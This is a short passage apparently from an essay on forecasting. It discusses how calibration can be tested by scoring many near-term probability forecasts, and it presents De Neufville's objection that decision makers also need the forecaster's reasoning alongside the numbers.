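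The point about scoring is weaker for the reference question, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether 3 percent or 6 percent was the better forecast. It applies fully to the 20 nearer questions, and anyone who refuses to put numbers on those gives up the only practical test of their calibration. De Neufville objects instead that decision makers often don't know what to do with a probability on its own. They also need to know why the event might happen and what would make it more or less likely, so a forecaster should give them the log along with the number.
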